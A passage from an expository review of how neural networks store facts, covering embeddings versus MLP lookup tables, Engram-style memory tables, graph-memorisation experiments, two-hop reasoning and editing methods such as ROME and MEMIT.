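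The gap widens as the number of subjects, N, grows. With 8 relations, the researchers raised N from 128 to 32,768 and searched each time for the shortest embedding that gave 95% accuracy. When the network could learn its embeddings, the required length, d, rose by a roughly constant amount each time N doubled. With frozen embeddings, d grew in proportion to N if the MLP had a fixed 64 neurons, and in proportion to √N if it had 4d neurons. Both rates are what one would expect if the MLP is the lookup table. The MLP has about 128d weights with 64 neurons and 8d² with 4d neurons, so in both cases the number of weights grew in proportion to the number of facts.

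### Reading, changing and replacing the facts

In the first of three tests of the proposed mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation, from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, and tried it on subjects they had left out of the fitting. In networks with enough capacity, the maps almost always found the right answer. With frozen random embeddings, they did no better than chance, because a random vector contains no information about the subject.

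A fact can be readable from a subject's vector without the network using it. To test for use, researchers made the smallest change to the vector that would swap the subject's answer for one relation, then checked the network's output. The network usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. This slightly overstates how well the changes worked, because the researchers tried several versions of each and reported the best one.

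In the most telling test, the researchers replaced all the facts at once. They froze a trained network, reshuffled the answers for every relation, and used the linear maps to calculate the embedding each subject should have under the new facts. With these embeddings, the frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the questions correctly without further training. An MLP that stored the old facts would have scored at chance, and the networks trained with frozen embeddings scored close to that.

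### Mistakes when the embedding is too short

If an embedding is too short to keep its parts separate, the selector should return a mixture of the subject's answers. The network should then often respond with a true fact about the right subject that answers a different question. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks that were too small for 16 relations and sorted the networks' errors.

| Embeddings | Length | Questions answered correctly | Errors that gave the subject's answer to another relation |
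|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

Only 0.37% of random wrong answers would be of this kind. When the learned network with 48 numbers answered wrongly, it typically ranked the right answer third out of 4,096. The networks with frozen embeddings also made this mistake far more often than chance, probably because the lookup keys for two questions about the same subject share the subject's vector. But they made it much less often than learned networks with similar accuracy, so the frequency of this mistake can help tell the two kinds of storage apart.

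The data fit poorly with Ravfogel and colleagues' comparison to language models that confuse one capital city with another. Naming the wrong capital answers the right relation for the wrong subject, but only about 3% of the learned networks' errors gave the answer of a subject with a similar embedding. The most common error in the experiment was like giving a country's currency when asked for its capital. Language models rarely do this, perhaps because the question favours words of the right type, whereas in the experiment every relation draws its answers from the same list.

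### Where the bits went

An embedding whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects does not by itself show compression, because the parameter count must include the whole table of embeddings, as it did for the networks of Basareh and colleagues. Each random shuffle of 4,096 entities contains log2(4,096!) bits, or about 43,250. This is somewhat less than 12 bits per entity because each answer rules out an option for the later ones. Sixteen shuffles contain about 692,000 bits. A table of 4,096 embeddings with 128 numbers each has 524,288 parameters, so it would have to store about 1.3 bits per parameter to hold all the facts.

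The network also has a separate output-vector table of the same size and an MLP with about 131,000 weights. Counting these brings the figure down to about 0.6 bits per parameter, well within the range measured earlier for ordinary transformers. The facts have moved from the MLP into the embeddings, and the network has not compressed them. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar to that of a lookup design.

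The same arithmetic confirms that the facts did move. With embeddings of only 64 numbers and an MLP of about 33,000 weights, the network still got 99% of the answers right. The MLP would have needed 21 bits per weight to hold all the facts, several times more than anyone has measured in a trained network. The whole network, including both embedding tables, stored about 1.2 bits per parameter.

Learning the embeddings saved some weights in practice. The network with frozen embeddings that learned all 16 relations had about 4.2 million trainable weights in its MLP and output vectors, while the network with learned embeddings of 128 numbers had about 1.2 million. Both totals are above the minimum that the information requires, so the comparison measures how well training fills each kind of weight.

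In this setting, the result refutes the part of the lookup view that says attention or MLP weights must hold the associations. Nichani and colleagues had derived that claim from random embeddings, but a network free to learn its embeddings stored the facts there instead. The result does not refute the broader idea that each isolated fact needs its own entry. A subject's token selects an embedding row that contains the answers for that subject only, which is closer to a literal table than a weight matrix full of overlapping facts.

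The arrangement is geometric in a limited sense. In the invented biographies, two people with the same employer would share one part of their embeddings and so lie closer together than people with no attributes in common. But both embeddings would still have to contain that part, so the similarity saves no storage. In the random shuffles, no two subjects share an answer to the same relation, so the positions can't reflect shared answers.

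### Why written steps help

Storing facts in embeddings has a drawback, because a network can fetch an embedding only for a token in the text. Suppose a network has stored who buys for whom and who covers for whom, and the question is who covers for the person Ada buys for. Ada's embedding contains Bea's code, so the network can work out in its middle layers that Ada buys for Bea. But Bea's embedding stores who covers for her, and the network can't fetch it because the text doesn't mention Bea.

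Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways round this for a question with k steps, both using a network with k layers. In the first, the MLP stores the facts, using a number of neurons proportional to N × R, and each layer looks up one step. In the second, each embedding stores the answers to all Rᵏ possible k-step questions about its subject. With 16 relations and four steps, each embedding would need room for 65,536 answers instead of 16.

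A network that writes down its intermediate steps avoids the choice. Once it has written "Bea", it looks up Bea's embedding as it would for any other token, so the next step is an ordinary one-step question. A single layer is then enough for any number of steps, with embeddings of size on the order of R log N + k.

They also prove a lower bound for networks that don't write steps down. If D is the number of bits in one embedding and W the number in the attention and MLP weights, then

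W ≥ (R − 1) N log2(N/e) − N D − R D

The proof counts the ways to choose the shuffles. There are (N!)ᴿ, and at most N! of them give the same answers to all k-step questions, so the network needs at least (N!)ᴿ⁻¹ distinct states. Any of this information that the embeddings don't hold must be in the other weights. The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it can't explain why longer questions are harder.

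A second bound does depend on k, but it is weak. For a million subjects, ten relations, two steps and embeddings of 200 bits, the first bound requires no bits in the other weights, and the second requires only about 83,000. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their bounds and what they expect for medium-sized embeddings.

In experiments with 2,048 subjects and embeddings of 256 numbers, networks that wrote out their steps were almost perfect even on four-step questions with 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations rose. With frozen embeddings, networks solved only the easiest cases, whether or not they wrote out their steps. The networks had only one layer, though, while both designs without written steps use one layer per step, so lack of depth may account for part of the failure.

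In the path-star experiments, by contrast, networks found the first step of a ten-step path in one pass. They could do this because all the nodes on a path have that path in common, so one direction in the embedding space summarises many steps. The result of two random shuffles is as arbitrary as the result of one, so there is no shared structure to summarise.

### Signs of the same structure in language models

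Because most names span several tokens in language models, Ravfogel and colleagues examined the running vector at the last token of the name, in every layer of five open models with roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 4,610 entities, including people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and 42 relations, such as birthplace and architect. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from this vector to the output vector of the answer's first token, and tested it on entities left out of the fitting.

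At the best layer, the maps ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary for 58 to 66% of the questions about people, depending on the model, and for 33 to 46% of those about films. They worked less well on the input embeddings and usually worked best between half and four-fifths of the way through the network.

Because an AI model, Claude, had compiled these facts, the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a collection that matches Wikipedia text to database entries. They kept only facts that each model reproduced correctly. In three models, the maps were right 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps were right about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks, but only 30 to 40% of the time for place of birth.

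These results are weaker evidence than the experiments on small networks. A name often suggests a person's language or country, so a map can produce some correct answers without using any stored fact. Answers would also be readable in the middle layers under the lookup view, so finding them there doesn't show whether they came from an embedding or from MLP weights.

In a one-layer network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on sentences about the same entities, the embeddings held the facts. Linear maps recovered the answer 71% of the time from the embeddings and 52% of the time after the layer. When each entity had a single token, they were right more than 97% of the time. But embeddings made up about nine-tenths of that network's 7.3 million parameters. They make up about 1% of a language model with 27 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2,560-dimensional embeddings,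 where each row represents a fragment of a word.

### Language models with an added table

A designer can give such a model a larger table, with rows for longer pieces of text. Reading a row takes almost no computation, however many rows there are, and Ravfogel and colleagues cite this as the motivation for the Engram design in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*.

Engram hashes the last two tokens into eight row numbers and the last three into another eight. The model fetches those 16 rows and joins them into one vector. If "Michael" and "Jordan" are single tokens, the pair selects its rows directly, so no neuron has to compute the AND of the two names. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight. A gate reduces the fetched vector's contribution if it doesn't match the running vector.

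Engram was tested against a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters, 26.7 billion, and the same amount of computation per token. Engram replaced 17 of that model's 72 selectable experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Scores rose from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 50.9 to 55.9 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and works, the score rose only from 19.2 to 19.4.

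The PopQA result fits the bit count, since replacing experts with table rows adds no capacity. But the models had trained on only 262 billion tokens, which may not have repeated the rare facts often enough to fill the models' capacity. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters raised the score to 21.2. Reasoning seems to have improved because the early layers no longer have to assemble names from their pieces. The vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model.

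Later models show how much factual knowledge can end up in such a table. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) made every lookup return zeros in three released models and reran a set of benchmarks. The results table compares PopQA with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | PopQA, with tables | PopQA, without | GSM8K, with tables | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
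| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 | 20.9 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 | 26.6 | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 | 11.8 | 90.8 | 13.0 |

Without its table, DeepSeek's model lost half its score on rare facts and almost none on arithmetic. *Let the Gate Decide* reports an even larger loss for the same model, 36.8 points out of 52.4. LongCat's model, however, collapsed on nearly everything, so removing a table can disable a network that relies on it for more than facts. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) summarises a similar test on an Engram model. Without the table, the model lost 56 to 71% of its score on factual recall and 7 to 19% on reading comprehension, but also 33 to 64% on mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning.

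The gates show which lookups matter most. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", *Let the Gate Decide* found a gate of 0.035 at "The" and gates of 0.20 to 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Compressing the tables to about one bit per number lowered scores by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. At two bits per number, Han and colleagues found almost no loss in DeepSeek's model, and its tables shrank from 203 to 51 gigabytes.

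Developers have since made the tables larger. Kellogg reports that Qwen4-35B has 20.5 billion parameters in its table, in addition to the 35 billion in its name. Guyot (2026) reports in *Qwen4-Max* that the table of the largest model in the family has 328 billion.

It is unclear from these tables whether their rows have the structure that Ravfogel and colleagues describe. Each row belongs to a phrase, not a person, and several phrases may share it. Han and colleagues found that the most frequently read rows share some directions. In DeepSeek's tables, 16 directions accounted for about 20% of these rows' content, compared with 6% for random vectors. Sums of shared attribute vectors would produce this pattern, but so would many other kinds of structure. Han and colleagues were looking for a better way to compress the tables and did not try to read particular facts from the rows.

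## Whether memorisation alone produces structure

Two teams trained transformers to memorise the links of small graphs and came to opposite conclusions about whether the networks also formed a map of the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a network arranged the 15 nodes of a ring in a circle. In November 2026 Reddy and colleagues reported that networks memorised rings of 16, 60 and 150 nodes perfectly but formed no map of any of them.

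### Perfect recall without a map

Reddy and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, each with eight layers and about 1.6 million parameters. As in the other team's experiments, the network received one node and had to output a node that the first one leads to. After training, every network output a correct next node at least 99.9% of the time.

The graphs came in five kinds, usually with 60 nodes. In a chain or a ring, each node leads to the next one. A star has one hub linked to all the other nodes. In a 3-regular graph, every node has three links, placed at random. A small-world graph starts as a ring in which each node is linked to the two nearest nodes on either side, and about a fifth of those links are then moved to random places.

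The researchers looked for a map by comparing the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the network's vectors for each pair of nodes with the number of steps between them in the graph. Their main measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 if pairs that are more steps apart always have vectors that are further apart, and about 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

| Graph | Main experiment | All links two-way | Training on walks of eight nodes |
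|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Small-world | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Links in the main experiment were one-way, except in the small-world graph. The star graph has no score because it has too few different distances to rank.

A separate score measured whether the vectors closest to a node's vector belonged to its true neighbours. Chance gives about 0.5. The ring scored 0.56 and the small-world graph 0.95.

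The pattern held under most changes to the design. Scores on the chain and the ring stayed between −0.02 and 0.07 when the researchers varied the embedding size from 32 to 256 numbers, changed the number of nodes to 16 or 150, or trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all the correct answers. A network without attention, and even an embedding table followed by a single matrix, still scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on the small-world graph and about zero on the chain.

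### Interchangeable nodes or shared answers

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to how interchangeable the nodes are. Moving every label on a ring one place round gives the same ring, and a 60-node one-way ring has 60 such relabellings. Many arrangements of vectors then fit the training data equally well, and nothing in training favours one that reflects distance. In an irregular graph, nodes play different roles, so the network has fewer ways to memorise the links.

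The explanation has a gap, because relabelling a ring doesn't change the distances between its nodes. Two nodes five steps apart stay five steps apart, so a circle would suit all 60 versions. Neither symmetry nor irregularity prevents a network from storing the links in a table.

The data don't fit the symmetry account well either. No relabelling preserves a one-way chain, since every node is a different number of steps from the end, yet the chain scores as low as the ring. Reddy and colleagues therefore add a second kind of interchangeability, from the task, and estimate it from how uncertain the next node is. This uncertainty is zero for the chain and the ring, about 0.9 bits for the 3-regular graph and about 2 bits for the small-world graph, which ranks the graphs in the same order as their scores.

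They also tried to separate the two kinds by moving different numbers of links in the small-world graph. With no links moved, the graph is perfectly regular and 120 relabellings leave it unchanged, but the score was already 0.56. Moving a tenth of the links removed all the symmetry and raised the score to 0.64. Scores for the regular version varied by about 0.10 from run to run, so breaking the symmetry had at most a modest effect.

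A simpler explanation is that nearby nodes in the small-world graph share answers. Before any links move, two adjacent nodes share two of their four neighbours. Because the output scores are dot products with the final vector, two nodes with many of the same answers need similar final vectors. Adjacent nodes in a simple ring share no answers. The small-world scores across layers fit this explanation, at 0.50 in the input embeddings, about 0.4 in the middle layers and 0.63 at the end, where shared answers matter most. Reddy and colleagues come close to this explanation when they credit the small-world result to overlapping sets of successors.

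### The two designs side by side

| | Noroozizadeh and colleagues, small graphs | Noroozizadeh and colleagues, path-star graphs | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | about 15 | up to 50,000 | 16, 60 or 150 |
| Direction of links | two-way; one-way also worked in a transformer | two-way | one-way, except small-world; two-way in a separate test |
| Output vectors | same as the embeddings; separate in one test | same as the embeddings | not specified |
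| Layers between embeddings and output | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Numbers per embedding | 32 in the transformer, 512 in a simpler network | 384 or 784 | 32 to 384, usually 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 in most runs | 0.00005; 0.01 when training on links only | 0.001 |
| Length of training | 500 to 10,000 steps | 50,000 passes through the data | 10,000 passes through the data |
| Vectors examined | embeddings | embeddings | final layer; all layers in a separate test |
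| Test for a map | plots, cosine similarity, eigenvectors | cosine similarity, finding unseen paths | Euclidean distance against steps |

Several of these differences can't explain the disagreement. With 60 links and 32 examples per step, 10,000 passes come to about 20,000 steps, so the networks without a map trained longer than the small networks with one. Reddy and colleagues also used stronger weight decay (0.1 against 0.01), and stronger decay made the map clearer in the other team's experiments. Reading the final layer instead of the embeddings doesn't explain the result, because the ring scored only 0.06 in the embeddings.

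Direction matters more, because on a one-way ring of 60 nodes, B may be one step from A while A is 59 steps from B, but the straight-line distance between their vectors is the same both ways. A perfect circle would therefore score well below 1 on the one-way test. It would score exactly 1 with two-way links, so the two-way test is fairer. The ring scored 0.15 on that test, which is a little better than 0.04 but still far from a circle.

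The other candidate is the zigzag, in which neighbours lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together. Such a layout can represent all the links in an orderly way and still fail a distance test. Suppose a network puts the nodes of a 60-node two-way ring on a circle, then raises every second node well above the others. The layout's rank correlation falls from 1 to about 0.45. If the network also moves each raised node to the opposite side of the circle, every node ends up almost directly opposite its neighbours, and the rank correlation falls to about −0.05. A middle layer that reverses signs could still use this layout to rank each node's two neighbours first.

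Two-way rings might well produce something similar in the final layer. In a ring A, B, C, D, A and C share the answer B, while A and B share no answer, so the final vectors of nodes two steps apart should be more alike than those of neighbours.

However, the one-way rings show no sign of a strong zigzag. Neighbours were on average 96% as far apart as nodes in general, whereas a strong zigzag would put them further apart than average. A lookup table with unrelated keys would also produce nearly equal distances between all the nodes. The two-way test doesn't include this ratio, so a zigzag remains possible there. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on distance could miss some kinds of organisation. Measuring how much of the vectors lies along each eigenvector of the graph would settle this for their rings.

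The sharpest remaining conflict is between two similar transformers, both with 32 numbers per embedding. One formed a circle from a ring of 15 nodes, while the other scored −0.02 on a test for a map after learning a one-way ring of 16. Besides the direction of the links and the test used, the two differed in depth, learning rate and possibly in whether they used the same vectors for input and output. The starting size of the embeddings may also have differed, but Reddy and colleagues don't report theirs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had already turned a circle into a pure table by starting with large embeddings and training slowly. If Reddy and colleagues also started with large embeddings, both results could be correct, and the outcome would depend on a setting unrelated to the facts.

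### Links, capacity and longer tasks

Besides training settings, researchers have suggested several properties of the facts and the task that might lead a network to form structure. One is links between facts, since there is nothing to map if no two facts share an entity. Reddy and colleagues used chains and rings of linked facts, and their tests detected no map, so links alone don't seem to be enough.

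Another proposed explanation for structure is limited capacity. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute to Jiang and colleagues the earlier view that structure matters only in networks too small to store the facts as a table. They reject it because their maps also formed in networks with capacity to spare. Reddy and colleagues' graph results give the view some support. On 3-regular graphs, structure weakened as embeddings grew, with the rank correlation falling from 0.62 at 32 numbers per embedding to 0.54 at 64, 0.33 at 128 and 0.28 at 256. The small-world graph's score hardly changed with embedding size, and the ring's stayed near zero even at 32. Capacity therefore seems to matter when the graph only weakly favours forming a map. Morris and colleagues' text models, which memorised passages until they ran out of capacity, fit the same idea.

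Training on longer sequences might also favour a map. Reddy and colleagues tested this with random walks of eight nodes and saw little change. But the next node in a random walk depends only on the current one, so the network never had to relate nodes more than one step apart. The path-star task does require this, because the network has to connect the end of a path with its beginning.

### A table first and structure later

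Noroozizadeh and colleagues base their claim that a lookup table often comes first mainly on studies of two-hop questions, such as what year Barack's wife, Michelle, was born.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* used 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The network was trained on all 40,000 single facts and on many two-hop questions with their answers. It fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9.2% of unseen two-hop questions correctly. Its accuracy on these questions then rose to nearly 100%, which took about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

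The study explains the change by the number of facts each method must store. The main set has 7.2 two-hop answers for each single fact, so storing everything separately takes about 314,000 entries. A network that works out the two-hop answers stores the single facts once in its lower layers and again in its upper layers, which takes at most 80,000 entries. Weight decay slowly favours the smaller solution. The change came sooner with stronger weight decay or more two-hop answers per single fact.

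This explanation doesn't carry over to the rings and path-star graphs, where a map takes about as much space as a table.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tracked the vector for the middle entity, Michelle in the example. While the network was only memorising, they could already read the entity's name from that vector 92% of the time when its fact also appeared in two-hop training questions. The vectors for the same entity in different questions were scattered at first but later gathered into a tight cluster, and accuracy on unseen questions rose at about the same time. In larger networks and on three-hop questions, the clusters formed well before accuracy improved, so Ye and colleagues consider clustering necessary but not sufficient.

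Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested whether the network used these vectors. They replaced the vector for the middle entity with one from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, this swap usually made the network give the wrong answer. Later, the network usually still answered correctly, so the two vectors had become interchangeable.

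In a related test, *AlignSAE (2025)* used a sparse autoencoder with features tied to particular concepts. Each concept activated its own feature 38.4% of the time after ten passes through the data and every time after forty. The features became orderly before the network could reliably answer unseen questions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, dispute that grokking produces a new way of reasoning. They studied transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. For facts that appeared in many two-hop training questions, the network found the middle entity and used it from early in training. The remaining 5% of facts appeared only on their own, and the network took much longer to use the same method on them, with accuracy settling after about a million steps. When the researchers added two-hop questions about those facts, the network reached the same solution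 within 300,000 steps.

He and colleagues also trained a network with additional questions that used the 5% of facts only as the second hop. Its accuracy jumped late in training, as in grokking, but its intermediate layers never represented the middle entity. A late jump in accuracy therefore does not prove that the network has reorganised its facts.

These studies support the claim that a table often comes first, but they provide less evidence about geometry. A cluster shows that the network represents Michelle the same way in different questions, but not that her vector lies near Barack's or near those of other entities two steps away. Even after the clusters had formed, ordinary transformers failed when the second hop was a fact they had seen only on its own. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the upper layers, which had learned to output a finished answer but not to look up such a fact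 from the middle entity's vector. Reusing the same layers for both hops largely solved the problem.

Ordinary text may rarely provide the conditions for such a change. *Grokking in the Wild (2025)* argues that a network learns to combine facts about a relation only if it sees enough multi-hop examples of that relation, and a survey, *Opening the Black Box (2026)*, reports that natural text often has too few. The survey also notes that large models go through the change at different times for different subjects, so an average over all subjects could hide it. Allen-Zhu tested an easier case in November 2026, with the facts written in the prompt. The network had to find a person's birth year from a statement that the person was born in the same year as someone else. Even a network with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had barely learned to answer without writing out the middle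 step.

### Structure that a task doesn't reward

The disagreement bears on one premise of the Google DeepMind team's argument that a network can only look up isolated facts. The team held that a network doesn't need meaningful intermediate states when the task doesn't reward them, so it won't form any. The two-hop studies don't test this premise, because their training questions reward a consistent representation of the middle entity.

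Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that networks trained only on single links formed maps that grouped the nodes of each path together, although a lookup table would have answered every training question. The group a node belongs to is a meaningful feature, because many nodes share it and it helps predict which nodes are linked. A definition of pure memorisation that considers only features existing before training misses this one, which a network can build only from the links it has memorised.

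Reddy and colleagues show that a network can also behave as the team expected. Their chains and rings didn't reward placing neighbours close together, and the network apparently didn't do so. They did find a map in the small-world graph, but nearby nodes there shared answers, so the task itself rewarded similar vectors. The premise that memorisation alone produces structure is therefore not a general law, although it may describe what many networks do under common training settings.

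The argument also needs only a weaker premise than this one when the facts have no links at all. In a list of people with random birth dates, two people who share a date could end up with similar vectors because they need the same answer. That similarity would come from the stored dates and would not help the network recall anyone else's. Neither team trained on such facts, so their disagreement is about arbitrary facts that share entities.

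## What changing one stored fact does to the others

Another way to test the two positions is to change one fact in a trained network and check the others. The others should stay the same in a strict lookup table, but in a geometric memory, moving an entity to fit a new fact should disturb facts about its neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this may limit how cleanly anyone can edit or delete a fact. Most research on editing, though, had the practical aim of updating language models without retraining them.

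### Rewriting one entry

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the output weights of an MLP layer as an associative memory. They used causal tracing to find the right layer. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name (here, "The Space Needle"). In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

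Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) edits a stored fact by changing the weights of a single layer. For example, it can be used to try to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and average the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k.
2. Use gradient descent to find a layer output, v, that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
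3. Add one outer product to the layer's output weights W, so that the key k returns v:

new W = W + (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C, which is estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. In *Factual Association*, Kowshik and Feucht (2024) call C⁻¹k the "unskewed" direction of the key. Using this direction steers the update away from directions that many other keys share.

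The new matrix returns exactly v for the key k. For any other key j, it returns the old output plus p × (v − Wk), where

p = (kᵀC⁻¹j) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The number p is the share of the change that carries over to the other fact. If keys of length 1 are spread evenly in all directions, C cancels out and p is the dot product of the two facts' keys. Editing the fact with key (1, 0) then doesn't change the fact with key (0, 1), but it changes a fact with key (0.6, 0.8) by 60% as much.

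Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, and counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also checked neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true. For example, if an edit makes the model place Paris in another country, it should still place Marseille in France. The table also shows later results for thousands of edits.

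| Method and model | Edits | New answer wins | New answer wins when reworded | Neighbours keep their answer | Neighbours before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 78.1% |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 83.5% |
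| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 83.5% |

A single ROME edit behaved much like a change to one table entry. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. The edits also worked in only one direction, as one would expect of an associative memory. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmarks.

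However, these successes are weak evidence that the layer was a table before the edit, because the formula makes any matrix return v for k.

### Thousands of edits

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its performance started to decline at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed a successor called MEMIT, which writes many facts at once. It doesn't require each key to return its new value exactly. It minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together, by adding

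R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

to the weights. K holds the new keys, R holds the difference between each new value and the layer's current output, and C₀ stands in for all the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, are layers 3 to 8.

With 10,000 edits, MEMIT kept nearly all the new facts, while ROME's scores fell to about 50%, which is chance level for choosing between the two answers. But MEMIT's score on neighbouring facts fell by almost ten points, and making the edits one at a time does more harm. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that recall of neighbouring facts declined continuously as MEMIT made sequential edits to GPT-J.

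Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, showed that interference between stored associations predicts this decline. After n edits, the output for an old fact has shifted by

p₁ × (change 1) + p₂ × (change 2) + … + pₙ × (change n)

where each p measures the overlap between the old key and one edited key. If the keys were at right angles after the correction by C, every p would be zero and editing would do no damage. In every layer of every model they examined, from the GPT-2, Llama, Pythia and GPT-J families, some keys overlapped. Most values of p were close to zero, but a few were large, so an edit should leave most facts nearly untouched and damage a few badly. The overlap was smaller in larger models. None of this requires the keys to form a map of how the facts are related.

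### Where a fact seems to be and where editing works

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this choice fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. But on average, a ROME edit at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%.

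The strength of the tracing result at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would work. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. When Hase and colleagues tried to erase or strengthen facts, or used other editing methods, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

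Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the running vector. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit may therefore leave the original entry in place and add a stronger one elsewhere, so it can't reveal how the network stored the original. This undermines a common argument for storage in one place, that a fact must be in a certain layer because changing that layer changes the answer. Causal tracing may still be right about which vectors carry the fact.

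### Facts that should change and facts that shouldn't

Tests on neighbours cover only facts about other subjects that should stay the same after an edit. They don't show whether the edit also changes the facts that follow from it, or whether it leaves other facts about the same subject alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives someone a new mother, their siblings should change too, because the new mother's children are now their siblings. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, his mother should stay the same.

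Cohen and colleagues tested models on facts within two hops of each edit. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy with ROME, MEMIT and an earlier method, MEND, ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5% of the questions about logical consequences and about 38% of those that combined the edited fact with another one.

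The model also kept only 37.6% of the tested facts about the same subject that should not have changed. The design of ROME offers a simpler explanation than extensive damage to related facts. Its key represents the subject without the relation, so when the layer looks up Prince's mother, it probably uses nearly the same key as for his siblings. The leak p is then close to 1. The penalty in ROME's second step protects only general statements about what the subject is.

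If a model stored facts in a strict lookup table, editing one fact would leave its answers about related facts unchanged. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 cases in each of three models where an edit made with ROME failed to update a related fact correctly. The model gave its old answer in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer or a reply such as "unknown", so the edit had changed its answer about the related fact without making it consistent with the new fact.

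When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", models often answered correctly. In LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, this scored 29 points higher on average than ROME, which edits the weights. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences of a fact in its prompt, but it did this much less often when the fact was edited into its weights.

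### Damage to facts with no obvious connection

Some edits also affect facts that seem unrelated. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes most side effects to correlations between the model's internal vectors, which need not match what people regard as related. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar vectors predict which facts an edit will affect. Before any editing, they recorded the running vector at the last token of the subject's name for 11,427 facts and compared the vectors of pairs of facts. They then edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how much the model's output for the other changed.

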